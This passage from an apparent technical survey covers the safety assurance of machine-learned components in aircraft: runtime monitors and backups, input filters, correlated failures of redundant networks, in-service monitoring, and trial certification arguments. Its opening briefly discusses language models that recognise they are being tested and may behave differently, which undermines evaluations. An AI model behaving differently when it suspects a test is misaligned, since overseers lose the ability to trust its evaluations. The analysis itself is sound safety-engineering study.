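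A model considering that it might be in a test doesn't prove that it behaved differently as a result. But if it might have, the tests can't be assumed to represent real use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests but shows suspicion that it is being tested in 960 of them. The usual upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If only the other 40 tests resemble real use, the bound is about 7 per cent. Even that may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

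More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or observe the model in actual use, but they then need a way to check that the model no longer suspects a test.

A language model with frozen weights can still recognise a test, because it can infer from a long conversation that the situation looks artificial. The small perception network only turns one image into a few numbers. It has no memory of earlier images and no information about why somebody is running it, and nothing in its training rewards it for working that out. The same image gives the same answer on a test bench and in flight, provided the computer performs the same arithmetic.

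The network may still do worse on real camera images than on simulated ones. Engineers can measure the difference by recording images in flight, labelling them independently and running them through the network on the ground.

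## Limiting harm through system design and monitoring

Because no practical search can show that a network contains nothing harmful, engineers can assume that it will sometimes behave badly and design the rest of the system to prevent unacceptable harm when it does. This approach fits the definition of innocuity, which allows unintended behaviour as long as its impact is acceptable. It also moves most of the burden of proof from the network to simpler parts that engineers can specify, trace and test by ordinary methods.

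The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to the problem of safely trying out new controllers on critical systems. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches the system and, when necessary, switches control to a simple backup that engineers trust. The backup doesn't have to do the same job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. For example, a learned component might drive an aircraft to the runway, while the backup can only stop it.

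### A taxiing aircraft and a holding line

Suppose a learned component uses camera images to steer an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway and choose its speed. The aircraft must not cross the holding line without permission to enter the runway. The backup is a conventional program that applies the brakes. The monitor uses wheel sensors, satellite navigation and a map, but not the camera, to determine the aircraft's speed and its distance from the line.

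At 10 metres per second, brakes that slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second need v²/2b = 25 metres to stop it. But switching at 25 metres would be too late. Half a second may pass before the brakes take hold, and the learned component may be accelerating during that time. The measured distance may also be wrong by a couple of metres. The monitor therefore has to switch when the measured distance falls to

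d = vt + ½At² + (v + At)²/2b + e

where v is the speed, t the delay, A the greatest acceleration the learned component can command, b the braking rate and e the measurement error. With t = 0.5 seconds, A = 1 metre per second squared and e = 2 metres, the thresholds are:

| Speed (m/s) | Braking rate (m/s²) | Distance at which to switch (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 34.7 |
| 15 | 2 | 69.7 |
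| 10 | 1 (wet surface) | 62.3 |

The monitor's calculation is the same whether the learned component misread a shadow, followed the wrong painted line or received an image unlike any in its training data, so nobody has to list the network's possible errors. That makes runtime assurance stronger evidence of innocuity than a list of proved properties, at least for this hazard. The argument relies instead on the brakes working and on the measurements and map being accurate. If the surface is wet and the monitor still uses the dry threshold of 34.7 metres, the aircraft can stop 28 metres past the line.

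Using the wet threshold every day would be safe, but it would make the aircraft brake unnecessarily in dry weather. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this trade-off by calculating in advance the states from which a backup can recover under different conditions. The monitor then combines the results that apply at the moment. On a wheeled robot following a path, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. However, its state consisted of only two numbers, its sideways error and its heading error, and the state of an aircraft in flight has many more.

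Stopping is an unusually convenient backup, and it isn't available to an aircraft in the air. Redman and colleagues call the choice of what to do after an alarm the "steering problem" and note that every application needs its own answer. Aircraft today usually hand control to the pilot, and *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that current safety assurance relies on transferring authority from an automated function to a human. MCAS showed that this can fail badly when designers overestimate how quickly pilots will recognise a fault.

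### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for this design. ASTM International, a standards organisation, wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. The architecture has an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must give these parts the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. They can guard any function that has not gone through accepted aviation processes, including a neural network.

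The standard separates the limit that the system must never cross, here the holding line, from the threshold that triggers the backup. Four things can then happen:

- The aircraft never reaches the threshold, and the learned component keeps control.
- The backup slows the aircraft, and the learned component takes over again once it behaves acceptably.
- The backup keeps the aircraft safe but can't hand control back, so the aircraft waits short of the line.
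- The aircraft crosses the line, which means that the runtime assurance system has failed.

Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect the trouble, and D_R the set in which some recovery function can deal with it, the system is protected only in

D = D_M ∩ D_R

the conditions that belong to both. If engineers have verified the brakes up to 15 metres per second, and buildings block satellite signals beside the terminal, the protection covers speeds up to 15 metres per second away from the terminal. The standard forbids relying on it anywhere else.

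Its most developed example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot is the untrusted component. The system compares possible escape paths with a digital map of the terrain and takes over when impact is imminent. Intervening too early annoys pilots, but if the system intervenes too late, a small error could be fatal. ASTM therefore asks designers to define an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

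In He and Schumann's extension of the ASTM design for their taxiing drone, the monitor can switch between two camera networks based on their analysis of where each performs well. It turns to a conventional fallback only if neither is good enough, which keeps the drone working more of the time. But the monitor never has the drone's true position to compare with, so its choice of network is only as reliable as that analysis.

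ASTM presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to assuring the component during design. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, disagree. They hold that a monitor does not remove the duty to assure what it monitors. Simple arithmetic supports them:

rate of harm = rate at which the component needs rescuing × chance that a rescue fails

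With runtime assurance, the rate of harm depends on how often the component needs rescuing as well as how often a rescue fails. Suppose one rescue in 10,000 fails. If the component needs rescuing every 10 hours, harm occurs at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is acceptable only for a major failure condition. If it needs rescuing every 1,000 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the target for a hazardous one. ASTM comes close to acknowledging this dependence on the component when it tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design.

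Brat and Pai also recommend that the backup operate safely from any state in which the monitor might activate it, and that nothing that disables the component should also disable the monitor or the backup. A shared power supply would violate the second recommendation, as would a shared camera behind a wet window.

The FAA has not decided how much credit to give such a design. Its June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed runtime assurance and contingency management (planning what an aircraft does when something goes wrong). It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

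### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check a network's inputs. An input filter scores how much each input differs from the training data and rejects those that score above a threshold. The score might measure how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training images, much as surprise coverage does for tests. If the filter rejected several images in a row, the attitude display could draw its X instead of showing a doubtful reading.

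A filter can reject an ordinary input, which is a false alarm, or accept an out-of-distribution one, which is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one error rate and raises the other. Suppose the scores of both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, and out-of-distribution images score three standard deviations higher on average. For a camera that takes ten images a second, the trade-off looks like this:

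| Threshold, in standard deviations above the ordinary average | Ordinary images rejected | False alarms per hour | Out-of-distribution images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 2,400 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 820 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 49 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1 | 84% |

Researchers often summarise a filter by the chance that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random ordinary one. For this filter the figure is 98 per cent, but a version that raises one false alarm an hour misses most out-of-distribution inputs. A regulator would need both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at the threshold the aircraft will use.

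Requiring several rejections in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than one might expect, because consecutive images are nearly identical. The miss rate is harder to establish than the false-alarm rate, because developers have plenty of ordinary images to test with but can measure misses only on the kinds of strange image they thought to collect. For example, a filter that detects fog may miss a cracked lens.

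An input filter cannot catch a wrong answer to an ordinary input. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is out of distribution, and that the network misreads 20 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million images, it makes about 200 errors on out-of-distribution images and 1,000 on ordinary ones, so even a perfect filter would remove only a sixth of the errors. It would not catch the reading of 12 degrees on a clear day when the true pitch is 3. A filter therefore helps mainly with unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense, which is output for inputs outside the operational design domain.

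### Why copies fail together

Aircraft designers traditionally deal with unreliable parts by fitting several of each. If three units fail independently, each with probability p, all three fail with probability p³. For p = 1/1,000, that is one in a billion.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause occurs with probability βp, and each unit fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. So

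P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

With β = 0.1, this is about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times higher than if the units failed independently. The shared cause contributes almost all of it, so adding a fourth unit would hardly help. To get back to one in a billion, β would have to be about one in a million.

Three copies of a frozen network give the same answer to the same image, so β is 1 for the network's own mistakes. Redman and colleagues explain that redundancy in aircraft mainly protects against hardware failures. Engineers accept identical software on each computer because they consider its assurance good enough, but the assurance of a learned component may not be. According to research cited in *GURU* (2026), operating experience in the nuclear industry shows that the main common-cause concern with ordinary software is faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence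 is to use different designs.

Training the networks separately helps less than one might hope, because some images are hard for all of them. Suppose 1 per cent of images show a cloud bank that resembles the horizon. Each network has a 50 per cent chance of misreading any such image and reads all others correctly. Even if the networks' chances are independent on each image, the results are far from independent overall:

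| | Predicted from the average error rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| One network wrong | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two networks both wrong | 0.0025% | 0.25% |
| Three networks all wrong | 0.0000125% | 0.125% |

In general, if θ is the chance that a newly trained network misreads a given image, two networks both misread a random image with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over images. Independence predicts only E[θ]². The variance, which measures how unequal the images are in difficulty, is the penalty.

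Engineers can measure how much the errors of two particular networks overlap by counting the images that both misread. In the example, there would be about 25 such images in a labelled set of 10,000. If the networks failed independently, both would misread only one image in 40,000. A modest test can therefore disprove independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that there is no feasible way to confirm it. They accept that a group of different networks is usually more reliable than its members, but nobody can say by how much in a particular case. They also say that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as developers deal with more of them.

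Using different kinds of sensor protects better against shared failures than using models from different training runs, because a cloud bank that causes errors in every camera has no effect on a gyroscope. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues more generally for combining dissimilar algorithms or sensors, because learned components often share design-level faults. Shared causes of failure are an obvious concern for the three-camera runway-alignment system that Paul, Prince and colleagues assessed for the FAA.

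### Guarding the component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two positions on how to make systems with learned components safe. From what they call the dependability perspective, engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with conventional ones. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers should assure the learned components themselves through careful development, analysis and testing. They treat these positions as the ends of a spectrum and favour the dependability end because, they argue, critical components require near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

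A guard simple enough to be free of faults allows a much stronger claim than a second network does. Suppose the learned component heads for the holding line too fast on one taxi run in 10,000, and assessors are 99 per cent sure that the guard's design is perfect. Leaving hardware failures aside, the aircraft can cross the line only if the component errs and the guard is imperfect. The probability is therefore at most

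1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The component's error rate can be multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect, provided that the doubts about the guard are unrelated to that error rate. Whether the guard is perfect doesn't change from one run to the next, so a difficult image can't make a perfect guard fail. Two imperfect networks can both fail on the same difficult image, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied.

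The strongest objection is that a guard for perception may have to perceive as accurately as the component it checks. The holding-line guard works because the line is on a map, but it would not stop the aircraft for a baggage cart left on the taxiway. To check whether the network has missed a cart, the guard has to detect carts itself, and nobody has written adequate rules for recognising them in images.

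A guard can fail if it relies on the same perception data as the system it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors detected the woman, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned path against the same unreliable data could not have been relied on to help.

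Redman and colleagues similarly concluded that an independent system-level monitor on an aircraft works only if ordinary avionics inputs are enough to perform the function. But much of the industry's interest in machine learning is in functions that ordinary technology can't provide, and those are harder to guard this way.

One of several responses is to change the operation so that a simple guard is enough. For example, a drone can stay inside a defined block of airspace, with conventional navigation checking that it does, and a driverless shuttle can run on its own track.

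Another approach is to give the guard an easier task. It only needs to detect that something solid is ahead, not recognise it as a baggage cart, and radar may be able to do this without machine learning. The guard also has few possible responses in the last second, mainly braking and swerving. However, it intervenes late and abruptly, and sometimes unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* instead brings the monitor and backup into the perception system and lets them exchange more information with the learned part.

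Bloomfield and Rushby's own reply is to add layers. A second learned system, different from the main one, can step in early and gently, and a conventional backup acts only if both fail. Nobody has to prove that the second system is safe, because its job is to make abrupt interventions rare enough to tolerate. They compare several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and control with no guard | Unassured | Nothing checks either |
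| Conventional guard using the learned picture of the world | Unassured | Whatever perception misses, the guard misses too |
| The same guard using a second learned picture | Unassured | The guard's picture may be the wrong one |
| Two different perception systems building one picture, with a conventional guard on actions | Weakly assured | It depends on the two failing differently |
| Conventional backup that needs no learned perception | Assured | But its interventions may be crude or too frequent |
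| The last two combined | Assured | The backup has to act less often |

They also suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar and braking in heavy traffic. The system then needs a component that recognises the conditions and chooses the right backup, and engineers have to assure that component as well.

These replies work for hazards that a simple sensor can detect, but less well for the camera network that reports attitude. Inexpensive gyroscopes could expose a sudden jump of nine degrees, because an aircraft can't pitch that far in a tenth of a second. But if a sloping cloud bank came gradually into view, the error might grow too slowly for them to detect. Gyroscopes accurate enough to catch it could measure attitude without the network. For a function like this, some of the evidence has to come from the network itself.

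Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe that the aviation literature gives designers relatively little guidance on how their choice of architecture affects safety requirements or the ease of assurance.

### Monitoring after approval

A runtime monitor also produces evidence about the component it guards. Brat and Pai recommend recording its data so that engineers can look for early signs of trouble. The record would contain thousands of successful interventions for every accident if one intervention in 10,000 fails. If an airport repainted its taxiways and the monitor began to intervene every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, engineers could see the change long before an aircraft crossed a holding line.

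Such records omit errors that the monitor did not detect. To find those, operators would also have to save a random sample of ordinary images and have people label them later. Redman and colleagues recommend adding inputs that led to undesired behaviour to the retraining data, so that the data become more representative over time.

Service experience can also build confidence gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a new system need not start with evidence for its whole lifetime. If few aircraft carry it in the first year, that year may require confidence in only 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, for which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing may suffice. The first year's record then supports the second. This relies on a strong prior belief that the system has no dangerous faults. With a 95 per cent prior, Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives at least a 96 per cent chance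 that a system that has run n hours without a dangerous failure will run another 10n without one. A simple conventional guard could justify such a strong prior, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution that systems with learned components may not.

Guarded designs have an advantage when developers retrain the network. ASTM expects runtime assurance to allow upgrades to the guarded function with few changes to the approval. The guard's record still applies because the guard has not changed. But the new network may trigger the guard more often or in new situations, so engineers have to check that the backup can recover from those too.

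NASA researchers want to shorten the time between detecting a problem and acting on it. Ancel et al. (2024) flew small drones with a system, separate from the untrusted autopilot, that assesses risk during flight and starts a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot. Prinzel et al. (2024) describe a wider programme that would make aviation's safety management more predictive. Speed matters because every aircraft of a type carries the same frozen network, so a fault found on one flight is present across the fleet. Operators may have to stop using the network in the conditions where the fault appears until a corrected version passes assurance.

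## Trial certifications of learned components

Several groups have tried to build a complete certification case for a learned component, from its requirements to the evidence that no harmful behaviour remains. Most worked on experimental or hypothetical systems. They could usually state what had to be true for the component to be safe, but found it much harder to show that it was true.

### How an assurance argument works

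A standard such as DO-178C prescribes what developers should do but leaves most of the reasoning behind it unstated. Learned components have no such standard yet, so an applicant has to write the reasoning out. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022), NASA's guide to doing this, describes an argument as an effort to convince another party of a conclusion by reasoning from premises.

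Take the guard that stops a taxiing aircraft before the holding line. Part of the argument for it might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The guard stops the aircraft before the holding line |
| Reasoning | It stops in time if it brakes early enough and knows how far away the line is |
| Premises | The braking threshold exceeds the stopping distance; the measured distance is right to within 2 metres |
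| Evidence | Brake tests; navigation recordings compared with a survey of the taxiway |
| Defeater | All the brake tests took place on a dry surface |

The engineers can answer this defeater by testing on a wet surface. Otherwise they can narrow the claim to dry days, or ask the regulator to accept the remaining risk.

A premise often needs its own argument. For example, the premise about measured distance depends on the accuracy of the map. Engineers keep dividing claims this way until every lowest-level premise rests directly on evidence, such as a test report.

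An assessor then has to check whether the premises would justify the claim if they were true, and whether they are true. When an argument about a neural network fails, it usually fails only the second check.

Wasson and Holloway start from the conclusion that a system has all three Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity), then ask what someone would have to show to reach it and what shared understanding of the terms and conditions this would require. They distinguish this argument from an assurance case, a larger package that may also contain test records and other documents. They see a written argument mainly as a way to help the applicant and the regulator negotiate an agreement. It helps them identify where they disagree but does not itself make the system safer.

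### A battery monitor at level D

Engineers at GE tried this approach in a series of studies for the FAA. The first, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), examines the backup battery that keeps a flight data recorder running for ten minutes if the aircraft loses its main power. Two small neural networks monitor the battery. One estimates its remaining charge, and the system recharges the battery when this falls to 30 per cent. The other estimates its health, meaning its capacity as a percentage of a new battery's, and the system signals that the battery needs replacing when this falls to 70 per cent.

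A wrong estimate could leave investigators without a recording, but it would not make an accident more likely. The team classified the loss of backup power as minor, which put the monitor at level D.

They wrote general premises that should hold for any component of this kind. For the network that estimates charge, they then chose evidence to match what DO-178C and the aircraft-level standards demand of ordinary level D software:

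| Property | Premise | Evidence proposed at level D |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover everything that the stakeholders need from the component | Review of the requirements |
| Intent | There is a way to verify the requirements | Review of the qualification plan |
| Intent | The development data contain no malicious or incorrect examples | None; premise dropped |
| Intent | The design deals with abnormal inputs | Review of the requirements and design |
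| Correctness | The developers trained the network on the intended data | None; premise dropped |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | Review of the data |
| Correctness | The component meets its requirements (two premises) | Test results |
| Correctness | The component handles abnormal inputs correctly | Robustness tests |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every harmful failure mode of the component | Review of the assessment |
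| Innocuity | The requirements mitigate all of these failure modes | Review of the requirements |

The team dropped two premises because they regard training data as the counterpart of detailed software requirements, which don't have to be reviewed at level D. This follows the existing standard, but the analogy is weak. A programmer decides what each line of an ordinary level D program should do, whereas a network's behaviour comes only from its data, so an unreviewed labelling error ends up in the product unless the qualification tests catch it.

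The data came from a NASA laboratory, where researchers repeatedly charged and discharged four lithium-ion batteries. The team trained the health network on three of the batteries and tested it on the fourth. They trained the charge network on only one. The experiments stopped once a battery had lost 30 per cent of its rated capacity, the same point at which the health network must signal that a battery needs replacing. Its training data may therefore include few or no examples of the worn-out batteries it is meant to detect.

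Paul and colleagues treated the laboratory cycles as a fair imitation of real use. They acknowledged that it may be impossible to guarantee representative data when operating conditions vary continuously. They also left some claims without evidence and marked them as incomplete in their diagrams.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) later stated in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that the battery trial had shown that their approach was viable, with arguments that sufficiently considered all the safety risks. Daw and Holloway, however, consider it a case in which engineers could establish innocuity but could not fully establish intent or correctness, because of doubts about the data.

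The two verdicts are partly answers to different questions. GE's engineers asked whether one can write a sensible argument about a neural network, and they wrote one. Daw and Holloway asked whether the battery monitor has the three properties. Their doubts about the data are well founded on that question, since one battery, or even three, can't represent all the batteries in a fleet.

Their verdict on innocuity is harder to understand. The 2023 argument infers innocuity from correctness, since a component that meets the requirements mitigates every harmful failure mode. If nobody has fully shown that the component meets them, this argument doesn't establish innocuity either. Daw and Holloway refer to the health network, whereas the 2023 report works through its arguments for the charge network, so they may have had a different version of the argument in mind. They may also have reasoned that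 no wrong estimate could do much harm.

### A runway alignment system at level A

For a harder trial, Paul and colleagues invented a system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointing along the runway after touchdown. It might serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated. They considered one version in which a person can override the autopilot and another in which nobody on board can. Steering the aircraft off the runway could be catastrophic in either case, so they assigned both versions level A.

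The design has a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a trained network. The filter rejects images that are unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. A flight management computer computes a correction from the three pairs of estimates and sends it to the autopilot.

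The team used public data and a small network from Stanford. The images come from one camera, on the right wing of a simulated Cessna, as it moves along one simulated runway. A program shrinks them just as in Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer's taxiing tests. There are 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Stanford's researchers trained one network on each set and a fifth on all four. The scores below add the average squared errors in position and angle, so lower is better:

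| Trained on | Tested on morning | Tested on afternoon | Tested on overcast | Tested on night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The networks trained only on daylight images fail badly at night. The combined network, which the GE team adopted, does much better at night and outperforms the network trained only on night images. Its score is still four to six times worse at night than by day. If the outputs are in metres and degrees, a score of 15.7 could mean a typical position error of about 4 metres with a perfect heading, a heading error of about 4 degrees with a perfect position, or smaller errors in both.

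A single average can't show whether a few images account for most of the error. Even a perfect result would have proved little at level A. If the test images were independent and none had produced a dangerous error, the 3/n upper bound on the error rate would be one dangerous error in 8,800 images. At one image a second, that is about one every two and a half hours, while the target is one in a billion hours.

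### The premises about intent and correctness

The runway arguments follow the same pattern as those for the battery, but with stricter demands. For intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The development data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples, and nobody may use the network outside the scope the stakeholders intended.

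Correctness depends on conditions on the training process, the qualification data and the verification. The people who qualify the component must use different data from the people who developed it. They check the network once after training and again on the flight computer or a suitable substitute. For the conventional software and hardware around the component, such as the program that shrinks the images, engineers can use either existing standards or the Overarching Properties. Daw and colleagues had earlier proposed combining the two.

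Paul and colleagues state what has to be true and leave the engineers on each project to produce the evidence. Applying the premises to their own example shows that much would be missing. The system requirement is that the perception unit "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway. It sets no limit on the error, so nobody could judge whether the night results are good enough. It doesn't mention the sideways distance, which the network also has to estimate. It covers only approach and landing, although the system is meant to work after touchdown and the images show an aircraft on the ground.

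A reviewer would reject these requirements as incomplete, and a real project would presumably have better ones. The intent premises were still useful here, because comparing them with the requirements is enough to find the gaps.

The data are too narrow to support the correctness premises. The images all come from one wing of one aircraft on one runway, so they can't represent the foreseeable operating conditions of an airliner. They also include nothing from the other two cameras, which see the runway from different positions.

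Another requirement, for robustness, is that the training data include every known variation in the inputs that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions, except adversarial variations. It does not specify how the network must perform after training, and a network trained on thousands of blurred images can still misread a new one.

The requirement's exception for adversarial disturbances also matters, because Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer's search used such disturbances to expose the weakness in the gaps between the painted dashes. Engineers who followed the requirement to the letter might never have learned about that weakness.

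### The innocuity argument

Because engineers can't always identify the parts of a network and trace them to requirements, Paul and colleagues base their innocuity argument on the component's behaviour as a whole. They define a failure condition of the component as any behaviour or failure that can contribute to an unacceptable impact, and rely on these premises:

- The component's safety assessment identifies all of its failure conditions.
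- A requirement mitigates each of them, either in the component itself or in something downstream of it.

The conclusion follows by contradiction. Suppose some part of the network could have an unacceptable impact. The resulting behaviour would by definition be a failure condition. The assessment would have identified it and a requirement would mitigate it, so the impact would be acceptable, which contradicts the assumption.

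This reasoning is valid, but its first premise assumes something very close to what an innocuity argument was supposed to establish. Because a failure condition is defined as any behaviour that can contribute to unacceptable harm, the premise amounts to saying that the engineers have thought of everything harmful the network might do. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that a list of failure conditions is complete. Their own list for the runway system is an illustration, which they say is not exhaustive.

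The argument can reasonably be defended, because assessors don't need to foresee every image that the network will misread. They can include one broad failure condition, a wrong estimate for an ordinary image, that covers all such mistakes whatever their cause. Paul and colleagues take this view. They count a wrong estimate for an ordinary image the network has never seen as a failure condition, even though they accept that occasional errors of this kind are normal for a network.

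A broad entry makes the list easier to complete but the mitigation harder, because the mitigation has to handle every possible wrong estimate. The perception unit can't do this, since it has no information besides the image and its training, so the team used three units and allowed mitigation downstream. In the battery study's argument, only requirements on the component itself had counted as mitigation.

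Their list also includes an image unlike the training data. The stated effect is that the filter rejects the image and the network produces no output, which assumes the filter works. If the filter fails to reject the image, the network will still produce an estimate, which should be counted among the wrong estimates that the downstream computer has to detect.

### When the units agree on a wrong answer

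The downstream requirement is that the flight management computer announces a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Read literally, every unit has to differ from the other two:

| What the units report | Does the alarm sound? | What the computer is left with |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong, two right | No | A correct majority |
| Two wrong in the same way, one right | No | A wrong majority |
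| All three wrong in the same way | No | Unanimous wrong estimates |
| All three different | Yes, after ten cycles | No estimate that it can trust |

On a looser reading, one dissenting unit might be enough to set off the alarm. That would help in the second case, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would make no difference in the third case, because three units agreeing on a wrong answer look the same as three agreeing on the right one.

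This case is too likely to dismiss, because the three cameras look at the same runway in the same light, and copies or near-copies of a network tend to fail together. The study's results show that the network is much less accurate at night, when all three cameras are affected at once. If the networks learned to follow a painted line, a strip of old paint could also mislead all three in the same direction.

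The delay also lets the aircraft drift before the alarm sounds. How far it drifts depends on the length of a cycle, which Paul and colleagues do not state. If an aircraft rolls at 50 metres per second and a wrong estimate turns it 3 degrees off the runway's direction, it drifts sideways by about 2.6 metres every second. At ten cycles a second, it would move about 2.6 metres before the alarm sounds. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the images were taken, it would move about 26 metres, more than half the width of a 45-metre runway.

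Even a prompt alarm only signals that the aircraft no longer has reliable guidance. The study classifies both misleading guidance and the loss of guidance from all three units as catastrophic. A pilot who is ready to steer could take over after the alarm. In the version with nobody on board to override the autopilot, something else has to keep the aircraft on the runway, and the study's requirements don't specify what.

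Paul and colleagues describe the three units as a simple example and note that there are other ways to do this. In their functional diagram, the flight management computer combines the camera estimates with other sensor data. A satellite position accurate to about a metre could reveal the error when all three cameras agree on a false centre line, so a requirement to compare the two sources would support innocuity much better than the existing alarm. The premise that every failure condition is mitigated is false for the current design.

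The authors present the work as a foundation and list what they still can't do. They don't know how to define an abnormal image well enough to design the filter, or how to give a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. They also lack an efficient way to test whether data are representative in a complex setting and a robust way to detect a network's failures while it runs. Each of these missing abilities is needed to support at least one premise.

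### Lights that the computer has to recognise

Luettig and colleagues built and tested a much simpler component, and were more explicit about the defeaters. Their system, ADIMA, identifies the device plugged into each port of an aircraft computer. It measures how the voltage changes with the current and recognises red, green, blue and yellow LEDs from the shape of the curve. One version controls cabin lighting, at level D, and another controls emergency lighting, at level A. Either version could start a fire if it misidentified another device as an LED and sent that device the wrong commands.

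The system uses two networks. An autoencoder first compresses the curve and reconstructs it. It was trained only on normal LEDs, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the device is not a normal LED. A classifier then identifies the colour.

The training and validation data covered 20 LEDs of each colour, measured 20 times each. The classifier named all of these correctly. It was always wrong on motors and empty ports because it could only answer with a colour, but it was usually 100 per cent confident, so its confidence would have been useless as a warning. The autoencoder detected these cases easily, with a typical error of about 0.00006 for an intact LED, 0.1 for an unknown device and 10 for an empty port.

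It was less accurate at telling aged LEDs from new ones, labelling 14 per cent of the new ones as aged and 16.5 per cent of the aged ones as new. The team considered this acceptable, because a new LED may have a short life anyway and an aged one still lights up. But the written requirement appears to allow only 5 per cent false positives and less than 1 per cent false negatives when the system predicts an LED's health. Either the system fails this requirement, or "health" was meant more narrowly than the requirement says, which would be a fault of intent.

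The most instructive error came from a test at different temperatures, which included a different type of green LED that behaves electrically like a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it because its curve was normal for a blue LED.

Luettig and colleagues then wrote an argument for the level A version and marked what they could not support. They left these defeaters open:

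- Nobody can confirm that the list of conditions in the operational design domain is complete.
- Rare combinations of conditions are hard to define, and data for them are hard to find.
- It is unclear which parameters and analyses a reviewer needs in order to judge the model.
- No guideline explains how to foresee every device that somebody might connect.
- No measure shows when there are enough test data.
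- The developers can't tell whether they have found every source of unintended behaviour.

The last of these is the defeater for innocuity. To guard against the causes it knew of, the team called for tests of the network's stability under noise, an analysis of which inputs affect the answer most, and an explanation for every outlier. None of these would reveal a cause that nobody had considered.

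The list is discouraging because the component is so simple. The team found that a single number is enough to describe the differences between the LED curves. If engineers can't resolve these doubts for inputs that vary in essentially one way, they will have more trouble with a camera image.

The same team compared its work with EASA's guidance and found 13 objectives that it had not covered, including the one for quantified generalisation bounds. Seven of the 13 do not apply at level D, and several others concern plans and procedures that a research project would not normally write. Working through EASA's objectives felt familiar to engineers used to DO-178C, while the argument was better at bringing out doubts. The two exercises complement each other, because a list of objectives helps a team remember each activity, but the team can complete them all and still not know whether the operational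 design domain is complete.

### Landing guidance, collision avoidance and engines

Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, applied the method to three publicly available systems and used defeaters to record the remaining doubts. They hoped that regulators could compare such arguments across applicants and so learn which practices work, since experts haven't had the experience on which standards usually rest. Daw and Holloway summarise the cases:

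| System | What the argument relied on |
|---|---|
| Camera-based guidance for landing | Quality of the training data, performance measures and detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Collision avoidance with a network that imitates a trusted table | Formal verification and a safety net during operation |
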